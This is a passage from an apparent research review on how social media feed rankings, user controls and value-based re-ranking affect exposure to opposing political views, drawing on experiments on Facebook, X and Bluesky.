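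Facebook's cross-cutting content in 2014, by contrast, consisted of news stories that friends had shared. Losing a few of those could be worse for a reader than losing the same number of insults from strangers. On X, a feed that followed stated preferences would probably show left-leaning users fewer conservatives than the engagement-ranked feed does, and many of the missing posts would be attacks. Right-leaning users may have less cross-cutting exposure to lose, since X's ranking already appears to show them fewer opponents than a feed of the accounts they follow would.

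## Randomised experiments that changed people's feeds

The audits compare what different feeds contain, but they can't show how people change after using a feed for weeks or months. To measure that, researchers assign feeds at random, so that the groups start out alike and any later difference comes from the feeds. The best-known experiments of this kind did not rank posts by what users said they wanted. The nearest substitutes are experiments with chronological feeds, which come from accounts people chose to follow, and one that offered people subscriptions to news outlets.

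### Facebook in chronological order

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several experiments during the 2020 US election. In one of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some consenting users got a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual ranking.

Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of users, friends, Pages and groups. A source counted as cross-cutting if its leaning was opposite to the user's, whatever it posted. A conservative cousin's holiday photo was cross-cutting for a liberal user, so the figures cover all content, not just political content.

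Cross-cutting sources, meaning those from the other political side, supplied 18.7% of Facebook's chronological feed and 20.7% of its ranked feed, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The share from like-minded sources was also lower in the chronological feed, at 48.1% compared with 53.7%, because moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took up more of it. Among content from sources that leaned clearly one way, 28% was cross-cutting in both feeds, so ranking showed people more from partisan sources but hardly changed the balance between the two sides.

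The experiment's results are less complete for political posts alone. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing notes that the ranked feed had less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological one, according to the experiment's supplement. The supplement gives no matching figure for cross-cutting sources, so it doesn't show which feed had the higher cross-cutting share of political content.

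The two feeds differed more in other ways. The chronological feed contained more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but only about half as much uncivil content. Participants with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ranked feed. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, reports that the chronological group spent 37% more time on the site than the average user, and the ranked group 73% more.

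Guess and colleagues found that these changes had no significant effect on issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge on either Facebook or Instagram. Issue polarisation is how far apart the two sides' policy views are, and affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Chronological order barely changed the balance between the two sides, so it was a weak test of whether cross-cutting exposure affects attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a study from the same project, provided a stronger test by changing the balance deliberately.

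The study first measured what American Facebook users normally saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter from them. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

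The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 users. For half of those enrolled, Facebook demoted everything posted by like-minded friends, Pages and groups. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

The table compares this feed with the others the project tested, including a companion experiment's feed with all reshared posts removed. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

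| Feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources | Everything else | Cross-cutting share of content from partisan sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 28% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 28% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 28% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 44% |

Demoting like-minded sources doubled the odds that a post from a partisan source came from the other side. But it added more posts from sources without a clear lean than from opposing ones. On a typical day, participants saw about 51 fewer posts from like-minded sources, 23 more from sources without a clear lean and 16 more from opposing sources.

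Participants also engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw than the control group did, and with a smaller proportion of the cross-cutting ones. A ranking model that learned from these reactions would have started to move like-minded posts back up.

Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed measurably. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong liberals or people who had seen a lot of political content, and none of their 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

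The small amount of politics on Facebook may explain much of this. If 7% of posts from every kind of source were political, the 16 cross-cutting posts added each day included about one political post, and the 51 like-minded posts removed included three or four. Many people would encounter more politics than that on television or in conversation.

The experiment also only reduced like-minded content. The researchers chose not to increase it for ethical reasons, and they acknowledge that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. In the Twitter audit, stated-preference ranking increased the share of political tweets from the reader's own side. The null results on Facebook are therefore only indirect evidence that such an increase would be harmless.

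### Emergency changes during the experiments

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues later argued that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for changes to the ranked feed that served as the comparison. At the start of November 2020, while the experiments were running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these measures cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported.

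In the chronological feed experiment, the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but part of that difference may have come from temporary measures rather than Facebook's ordinary ranking.

The measures may also have changed the political mix of feeds. Misinformation on Facebook mostly had a conservative audience, so demoting it would have removed cross-cutting posts from liberals' feeds and like-minded posts from conservatives' feeds. These effects would partly cancel out in an average across all users. The measures could also have made the ranked feed calmer, leaving a smaller difference for the attitude surveys to detect.

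This problem affects the experiment on like-minded sources less, because both of its groups used Facebook's ranking and so the emergency changes applied to both. Those changes could still limit how well the results describe Facebook in an ordinary month.

Even without this dispute, the reason for the null results is uncertain. The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for many years. Milli and colleagues add that such an experiment doesn't measure how ranking affects what people write.

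### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Removing an algorithm might not reverse any effect it has already had on people's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in 2023 by switching the algorithm off for some users and on for others.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked "For You" feed and 24% used the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

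Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model labelled each political post as liberal or conservative. Conservative posts made up a larger share of the ranked feed for both groups of users:

| Conservative share of political posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

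Ranking therefore increased cross-cutting exposure for Democrats. In 50 political posts, a Democrat would see about five conservative ones instead of three. For Republicans and Independents, the liberal share fell slightly, from 47.6% to 45.8%. Ranking multiplied the odds of seeing a post from the other side by about 1.8 for Democrats and 0.93 for the other group. Both factors are close to those from the Twitter audit five months earlier.

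The second group combines Republicans with Independents, who outnumbered them by about three to two, so it is a poor guide to Republicans. Combining them could also hide a larger change for either, and cross-cutting exposure isn't clearly defined for Independents. The labels had no category for moderate posts, so a neutral report about Congress had to count as liberal or conservative.

News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Among activists, the algorithm favoured the user's own side in both groups. A Democrat's ranked feed could therefore contain more campaigning from the left, even though the algorithm raised the overall share of conservative posts for Democrats.

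Switching the algorithm on changed people's political opinions, but switching it off did not. The table shows differences in percentage points between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
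| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

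Most of the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, many of whom were probably already receptive to conservative posts. Democrats had the larger increase in cross-cutting exposure, but their views hardly moved, so the change doesn't look like the result of hearing from opponents. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Still, the results show no sign that the extra conservative posts either converted Democrats or pushed them further left.

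The effect may depend on the time and place. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's algorithm promotes posts that attract engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). In another country or year, the same method might favour the left.

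### Accounts people followed because of the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching off the algorithm had no effect because people keep following the accounts it introduced to them. Participants who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but not significantly more likely to follow liberal ones. Participants who moved the other way did not significantly change whom they followed, so they would have kept seeing many of the same accounts.

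These new follows also changed the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts would have supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts in that feed for participants who had been switched to the ranked feed. This was a relative increase of 60%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. In a direct comparison of the two feeds, conservative posts were only 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked one. The first figure relies on labels for accounts and the second on labels for posts, but they suggest that an algorithm can affect exposure more through follows than through the order of posts.

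The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points. The evidence on follows is also limited. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed gave the researchers usable account details, so the rise in the share following any conservative account represents about ten people.

Differences between the two kinds of user offer another explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured. For example, people who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it more strongly.

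If the explanation based on follows is right, the algorithm influences which accounts people follow, so a list of followed accounts doesn't show what a person would have wanted without it. Two people with the same tastes could end up with different lists because they used different feeds for seven weeks.

The follows may still be sincere, just as people can want to read a newspaper they discovered through a friend. Some participants may have been glad to find new accounts, while others may have followed them on impulse and forgotten them. Both explanations fit the finding that people didn't change their lists after the algorithm was gone. Asking participants whether they still wanted posts from each account would help distinguish between the two.

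A platform that adopted stated-preference ranking would face the same problem. If it treated follows as statements of preference, it would preserve some of the old algorithm's influence. Asking users about individual posts would reduce this influence but not remove it, because many of those posts would come from accounts they follow.

### Adding opposing views

Neither the Facebook experiments nor the one on X added many political posts from the other side. Two earlier experiments added such posts directly, with different results.

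Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. To increase cross-cutting exposure, the account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and other prominent people on the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative in their policy views. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though this could have been due to chance.

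In *Social media, news consumption, and polarization*, Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People offered outlets from the other side saw more news from those outlets and became slightly less negative about the opposing party, but their political opinions did not measurably change. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reported a fall in affective polarisation of 0.96 points on a 100-point scale.

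These results conflict less than they appear to, because Bail and colleagues measured people's policy views, while Levy's positive result was about feelings toward the other party. People can come to dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more. The content also differed, since politicians' posts are often attacks or slogans, while news outlets mostly publish reports.

Consent may matter too. Bail and colleagues paid people to follow an account that many would never have chosen. Levy's participants could turn down any outlet they didn't want, so his experiment is closer to a feed based on stated preferences. It suggests that some people will accept sources from the other side when offered them, and that doing so can slightly improve their view of the other party.

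Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both. For these users, a feed that treated subscriptions equally would have been more cross-cutting than the engagement-ranked one. On Twitter, re-ranking by stated preferences made feeds less cross-cutting, but few of the opposing tweets were civil and nobody had asked to receive them.

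### Moving hostile posts up or down

If hostile posts are the main problem, changing how many of them people see might affect their feelings more than changing how many posts come from each side. Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A browser extension sent each post to a language model to detect anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between the parties, then moved such posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others'.

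The researchers selected posts for what they expressed, not which side they came from, so the effect on cross-cutting exposure would depend on which side wrote the hostile posts. If hostile posts were about as common on each side as in the Twitter audit, the experiment mostly changed the tone of the posts rather than the balance between the sides.

After ten days, moving hostile posts down reduced affective polarisation by about 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, and moving them up increased it. AAAS's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* compares the change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The researchers don't yet know how long the effect lasts.

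By contrast, the experiment on like-minded sources substantially changed the balance between the sides but lowered uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The platforms also differ. About half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political, compared with 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, so re-ranking political posts changes much more of the feed on X.

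It is harder to explain why switching between X's two standard feeds did not affect polarisation. One possible reason is that the feeds differ too little in hostility. In the Twitter audit, the chronological feed had only about a quarter fewer hostile tweets than the ranked one. The audit's participants felt worse about the other side immediately after reading tweets from the ranked feed, but such small reactions may fade before a survey seven weeks later.

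An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build feeds, also changed how much hostility people saw. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: an engagement-based feed, a version of it redesigned to be more diverse, or a chronological feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content, and made people worse at judging what behaviour others considered normal. The other two feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

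### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran the largest independent test of alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested two rankings of their own and three winning entries from a competition in which researchers proposed algorithms that might improve relations between political groups. They analysed data from 9,386 Americans who had installed a browser extension that altered the feeds as they loaded.

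| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals take typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
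| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news on topics that suit the user, from 95 outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Stray and colleagues have left the number of political posts people saw to a companion study, but the designs give some idea of how cross-cutting exposure changed. The two rankings that only reorder posts could not add opponents' posts to the pool. Add News probably increased cross-cutting exposure, since its outlets were politically diverse and could fill up to 15% of the feed. Suppose a feed has 85 ordinary posts, including 13 political posts from the user's side and 4 from the other. Adding 15 political news posts, split evenly between left, right and neutral, would raise the cross-cutting share of political posts from 24% to 28%.

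Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues calculate that this would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. People felt warmer towards the other side but also cooler towards their own. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

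The result on polarisation is plausible but not very secure. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the result passed the usual 5% significance threshold. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one passing would still be 40%. The estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so an unusual control group could have shifted them all. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Similar results from Levy and from Piccardi and colleagues make a real effect more likely.

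The effect might also be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. The few thousand participants were too small an audience to give politicians or commentators a reason to write differently.

Participants whose feeds used the rankings spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X than the control group, but about 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the added posts may have been unpleasant to read or replaced posts from accounts that people valued.

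This is a problem for anyone who hopes that stated-preference ranking will also reduce polarisation. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation, but users who found its posts unwelcome would probably tell a platform to stop showing them. Moving toxic posts down and constructive ones up reduced polarisation by almost as much, without a significant decline in people's reported experiences. This seems to be a change that users would accept, like the penalty for hostile tweets in the Twitter audit.

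## User controls and value-based re-ranking in practice

Some platforms now let users tell the ranking software what they want to see. On Threads and Instagram, users mostly do this by naming topics. Bluesky users can choose feeds that other people have built, and those feeds can be as politically selective as their builders like. Researchers have also built a system that ranks posts by users' personal values. Almost no one has measured how any of these tools change the political mix people see.

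### Topic requests on Threads and Instagram

Threads is Meta's text-based rival to X and has 500 million monthly users. Its first feed control, Dear Algo, is named after the phrase users type at the start of a public request (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). In June 2026 Meta added a private version, Your Algo (Meta, *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, 2026). Instagram's control, Your Algorithm, reached its short videos, called Reels, in December 2025 and its main feed on 10 June 2026 (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025, since updated).

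| Control | What the user can state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | More or less of something, described in a public post | Three days |
| Your Algo (Threads) | More or less of a topic, in private | One, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | More or less of a topic, picked from a list or typed in | No stated limit |

Meta's examples of Dear Algo requests involve podcasts, a basketball game and a television show. The company does not explain what would happen if a user asked to see fewer conservatives. If Dear Algo did follow such requests, one post from a well-known partisan could narrow thousands of feeds, because users can apply someone else's request to their own feed by reposting it.

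Engagement still matters under all three controls. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram fills the list of topics from the user's activity in the app. Anyone who never edits the list therefore keeps a feed based on revealed preferences. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta has not disclosed how much weight a Threads request has against other signals. When a user requests baseball, the software still decides which baseball posts to show, probably using predicted engagement. If the user then likes those posts, the likes could keep baseball in the feed after the request expires.

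Instagram's control also leaves out the most common kind of stated preference, following an account. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

### Turning politics up or down

Meta's separate control for politics lets users decide whether its platforms recommend political content to them, according to Meta's *User Control*, but they can't use it to indicate which side they prefer. TikTok's topic sliders similarly let users choose how much "current affairs" they see, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

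A control like this can still change cross-cutting exposure. In an earlier example, recommendations raised the cross-cutting share of a reader's pool from 5% to 15%. If that reader turned off political recommendations, the share would drop back to 5%.

Topic requests can have the same side effect. Suppose a liberal's feed has ten political posts, four of them about immigration. Conservatives wrote three of those four and one of the other six. If the user asks to see no more posts about immigration, the share written by conservatives falls from 40% to 17%, even if the user was only tired of the subject.

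Users who want to avoid a viewpoint have other tools. They can hide suggested posts that contain chosen words, or build a custom feed on Threads from particular people. A user who picks only political allies will have a one-sided feed, just as they would by following only allies.

Meta doesn't say in its announcements how many people use any of these controls or how the controls affect political exposure, and no independent study appears to have measured either. Use may be low. According to *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in June 2026 that the company was looking for ways to make people more aware of Your Algorithm, such as letting users open it by dragging down the home screen.

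### Choosing a feed on Bluesky

On Bluesky, a custom feed is a program that selects and orders posts, and anyone can write one. Feeds that a user pins appear alongside the platform's own (*Paper Skygest*, 2026). Bluesky had more than 44 million users and over 100,000 user-built feeds by May 2026, according to Knight Lab's *Bluesky*. A user's choice of feed does not expire, and the feed's builder decides whether it uses engagement at all.

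Most custom feeds select posts by keyword, according to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026). The choice of keywords can favour one side of a debate. A feed for "reproductive rights" and a feed for "pro-life" will both contain posts about abortion, but the first will draw mostly from supporters of abortion rights and the second mostly from opponents.

Other feeds openly select by viewpoint. Ketan Joshi runs a climate feed called Greensky and reviews applications from people who want their posts included. The rules exclude misinformation, abuse, climate deniers, "delayers" and advocates of fossil fuels. Many readers would see this as quality control, and they can read the published rules to see how the feed is selected. In the United States, though, the rules probably exclude more people on the right than on the left.

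The mix of posts available on a platform may affect cross-cutting exposure more than any feed's rules. Bluesky's users are widely thought to lean left, and political events drove much of its growth. Knight Lab reports that people downloaded the app 7.85 million times in November 2024, the month of the US presidential election. If 90% of the political posts on Bluesky came from the left, a feed that picked from them at random would be 10% cross-cutting for a liberal and 90% for a conservative. To give the liberal 30%, the feed would have to pick conservatives' posts at nearly four times the rate of liberals' posts.

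No published study appears to have measured cross-cutting exposure across Bluesky's custom feeds. *PolitiSky24* (2025) labels politically engaged users' stances towards the main candidates in the 2024 election. These labels could help researchers estimate how far the pool leans, but they don't show what appeared in anyone's feed.

The eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 election compared live feeds, but the researchers assigned them, so it doesn't show which feeds people would have chosen. Its "diversified" feed gave less weight to politically extreme users, according to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. That could make a feed more moderate without adding any posts from the other side.

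### Sliders and plain-language requests

MySky, a Bluesky feed by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, lets users control each stage of ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using the feed daily by September 2026.

One set of sliders determines the pool of posts. In the article's example, 30% of the weight goes to accounts the user follows, 20% to posts those accounts liked, 25% to authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% to posts that are popular across Bluesky. Raising one slider lowers the others. A second set controls ranking by predicted engagement, constructiveness and politics. The software then penalises repeated authors and topics.

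The panel has no slider for the share of posts from each side, but the source sliders could change that share. Suppose cross-cutting posts make up 5% of the political posts from the first three sources and 25% of the popular political posts. With the weights above, the pool would be 10% cross-cutting. Raising the weight for popular posts to 50% would increase that to 15%. But for a left-leaning user on Bluesky, the popular posts might be as one-sided as the rest, in which case the slider would make little difference.

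Sliders let users express only the preferences the designer thought of. Bluesky's Attie lets people build a feed by typing instructions as they would to a chatbot, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. A user could ask for polite conservatives who write about immigration, or for no conservatives at all. Plain language makes both requests easier, so its effect on cross-cutting exposure depends on which one people make. No field trial of a plain-language system appears to have measured that effect.

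People also have to be willing to use the controls. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, describe usability as a major barrier. Pilot, their system for Bluesky, puts the controls in the feed so users can adjust it while they browse.

### Ranking posts by personal values

Topic controls let users specify which topics they want to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks posts by the values they express, using the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' audit of X.

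The first step is to find out what the user values. In one version, people fill in a 57-item questionnaire that measures how important each value is to them relative to the others. In another, each value has a slider that they set between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more).

Next, the language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and scores it on all 19 values. A score of 6 means the post strongly supports the value, and 0 means it either doesn't express the value or contradicts it. The researchers checked the model against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. Its scores differed from the mean human score by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for an individual human labeller.

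The software then multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results:

$$\text{Score}(u,p)=\sum_{j=1}^{19} a_{uj}\,v_{pj}$$

Here $a_{uj}$ is the weight user $u$ gives to value $j$, and $v_{pj}$ is the score of post $p$ on that value. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about a church's free meals scores 5 on caring and 4 on tradition, so its total is 7. A post in which a senator boasts about crushing a rival scores 6 on power and 2 on tradition, so its total is −5. The software sorts posts by these totals and keeps X's original order for ties.

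The system gives a post that contradicts a value the same score, 0, as a post that doesn't address it. A post mocking religious tradition and a post about a bicycle repair both score 0 on tradition. A user who values tradition can therefore move supportive posts up but can't specifically move attacks down. As a result, the system is less able to filter out opposing views than its detailed controls suggest.

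### Testing whether people recognise their values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the system on posts from participants' own For You feeds on X. In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 Americans each completed four trials. In each trial, the software made two feeds of twenty posts from a pool of about 270, one with X's ranking and one ranked by a single value the participant had rated highly. Participants saw the feeds side by side without labels and had to say which one reflected the value more.

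Participants were right in 76% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About 37% of them got all four trials right, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They recognised 90% of the feeds ranked by caring but only 62% of those ranked by freedom of action. They did no better than chance on feeds ranked by respect for others, meaning a wish to avoid upsetting people.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the sliders themselves. The researchers limited some to one slider and let others move up to two, three, four, five or all nineteen. Participants who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time. For those who changed more than one, the figure was 62%, and it did not fall much further as the number of sliders rose.

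The 47 people who could move every slider tended to set them in line with their questionnaire answers, but the match was loose (average correlation 0.39). The order of posts in their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, which means the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50% expected from a random shuffle.

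Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from the low correlation that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see. The correlation does show that value ranking changes a feed a great deal. But errors in the model's labels would also push it towards zero, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from people's values.

Participants had to identify the value-ranked feed, not choose which feed they would rather read. Each took part in only one session, so the researchers don't know whether people would keep using such a feed. They also say X's algorithm might learn from people's reactions to the feed and start promoting similar posts.

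### Would matching values separate the political sides?

The researchers recruited people from across the political spectrum but did not report how re-ranking changed the political mix of participants' feeds. They acknowledge that users might see only posts that reinforce their views.

The result would depend on how closely values correlate with party and how selective the ranking is. In the earlier example, scores follow a bell curve and opponents' posts score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. The first values experiment kept twenty of about 270 posts. With a cutoff that strict, a balanced pool in the example would produce a feed that is 35% cross-cutting.

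A feed ranked by values could be politically balanced and still be an echo chamber. Someone who asked for posts that express caring might see Democrats and Republicans helping their neighbours, but never see either party's arguments about crime. Counting left-wing and right-wing posts would not show whether the feed hid the concerns behind the other side's policies.

### Requiring a minimum share

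One response is to guarantee every user some opposing posts. This may add few unwanted posts. About 24% of the tweets in the Twitter audit's engagement feeds were political, so a session of 30 tweets would include about seven political ones. If at least 30% of those had to be opposing, the session would need about two opposing tweets, compared with roughly one in the existing feed.

A simple quota of opposing posts would override the choice of users who have asked not to see the other party. It could also fill a feed with insults, because most opposing tweets in the audit attacked the reader's side. The platform would have to decide which side each user is on, including users who have never said. Requiring an even mix of left and right for every user avoids this problem. One entry in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, described in QUT's *BriX*, took this approach and combined a balanced mix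 of perspectives with posts meant to bridge divides.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a looser limit for value-ranked feeds, which would keep each user's settings within a certain range of what other people see. For example, if at least 5% of posts express tradition in nine out of ten users' feeds, the software could stop anyone from going below 5%. Most people would never notice the limit, but it would override the users with the strongest preferences. It would also weaken if many people turned tradition down, because it is based on their feeds.

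### Favouring posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version scores each post by its approval among the side that likes it less. Suppose 90% of left-leaning users and 20% of right-leaning users approve of a partisan attack, while 50% of each group approve of a report on a new hospital. On a platform where nine in ten users lean left and the rest lean right, the attack has 83% approval overall and the report 50%, so a popularity ranking puts the attack first. The bridging score is 20 for the attack and 50 for the report, so the report ranks first.

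Systems differ in how they estimate approval. A team at Indiana University estimates it from the people who engage with a post, combining the range of their political views with the emotions they express, according to CNetS, the university's network research centre. That could be difficult on Bluesky if few conservatives are there to react. The Diverse Approval ranking that Stray and colleagues tested used a language model's predictions instead. This works without an audience from both sides, but it depends on how well the model predicts an average partisan's reaction.

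Bridging doesn't guarantee cross-cutting exposure. A liberal reader may see posts that conservatives like but that other liberals wrote, and a feed of widely approved posts could consist mostly of neutral news. That feed would be less hostile, but readers might rarely see a strong argument from the other side.

This approach overrides users' choices less visibly than a quota does. Nobody has to see a post that their own side dislikes, but users miss posts they wanted when other people wouldn't approve of those posts. A socialist or libertarian who asks for arguments from their own side would get fewer of them. Small movements would suffer most, since their ideas have had the least time to win over anyone else. The hostility penalty in the Twitter audit overrode users' choices less, because it almost always just broke ties between tweets they had rated equally.

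Platforms might resist either kind of ranking. Jason Burton and colleagues tested alternatives to engagement ranking, and the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that these can lead people to form more accurate and less polarised beliefs. The researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary if companies see such alternatives as a threat to their business.

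### Asking how much disagreement people want

A platform could also let users choose what share of the political posts they see comes from the other side. This would respect the preference of every user who sets a share. But users could set it to zero, so the method offers the least protection to the people most likely to end up in an echo chamber.

Users who never choose a setting get the default. If a platform set the default at 30% cross-cutting content and one user in ten changed it to zero, average exposure would still be 27%, but those who changed it would see nothing from their opponents. The rest would see 30% because the platform chose it, and they might not know the setting existed. DiResta and Kramer make a similar point about the power of default settings on existing platforms. Asking people to choose when they join would make the choice more deliberate, but new users may not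 know what 30% would feel like.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using examples to show people how a control changes the feed. A platform could display three versions of the same evening's feed, with 10%, 30% and 50% disagreement, and let the user pick one. The samples would have to come from the posts available for that user's feed, because someone who accepts 30% after seeing thoughtful opponents may not want 30% if the available posts are less thoughtful.
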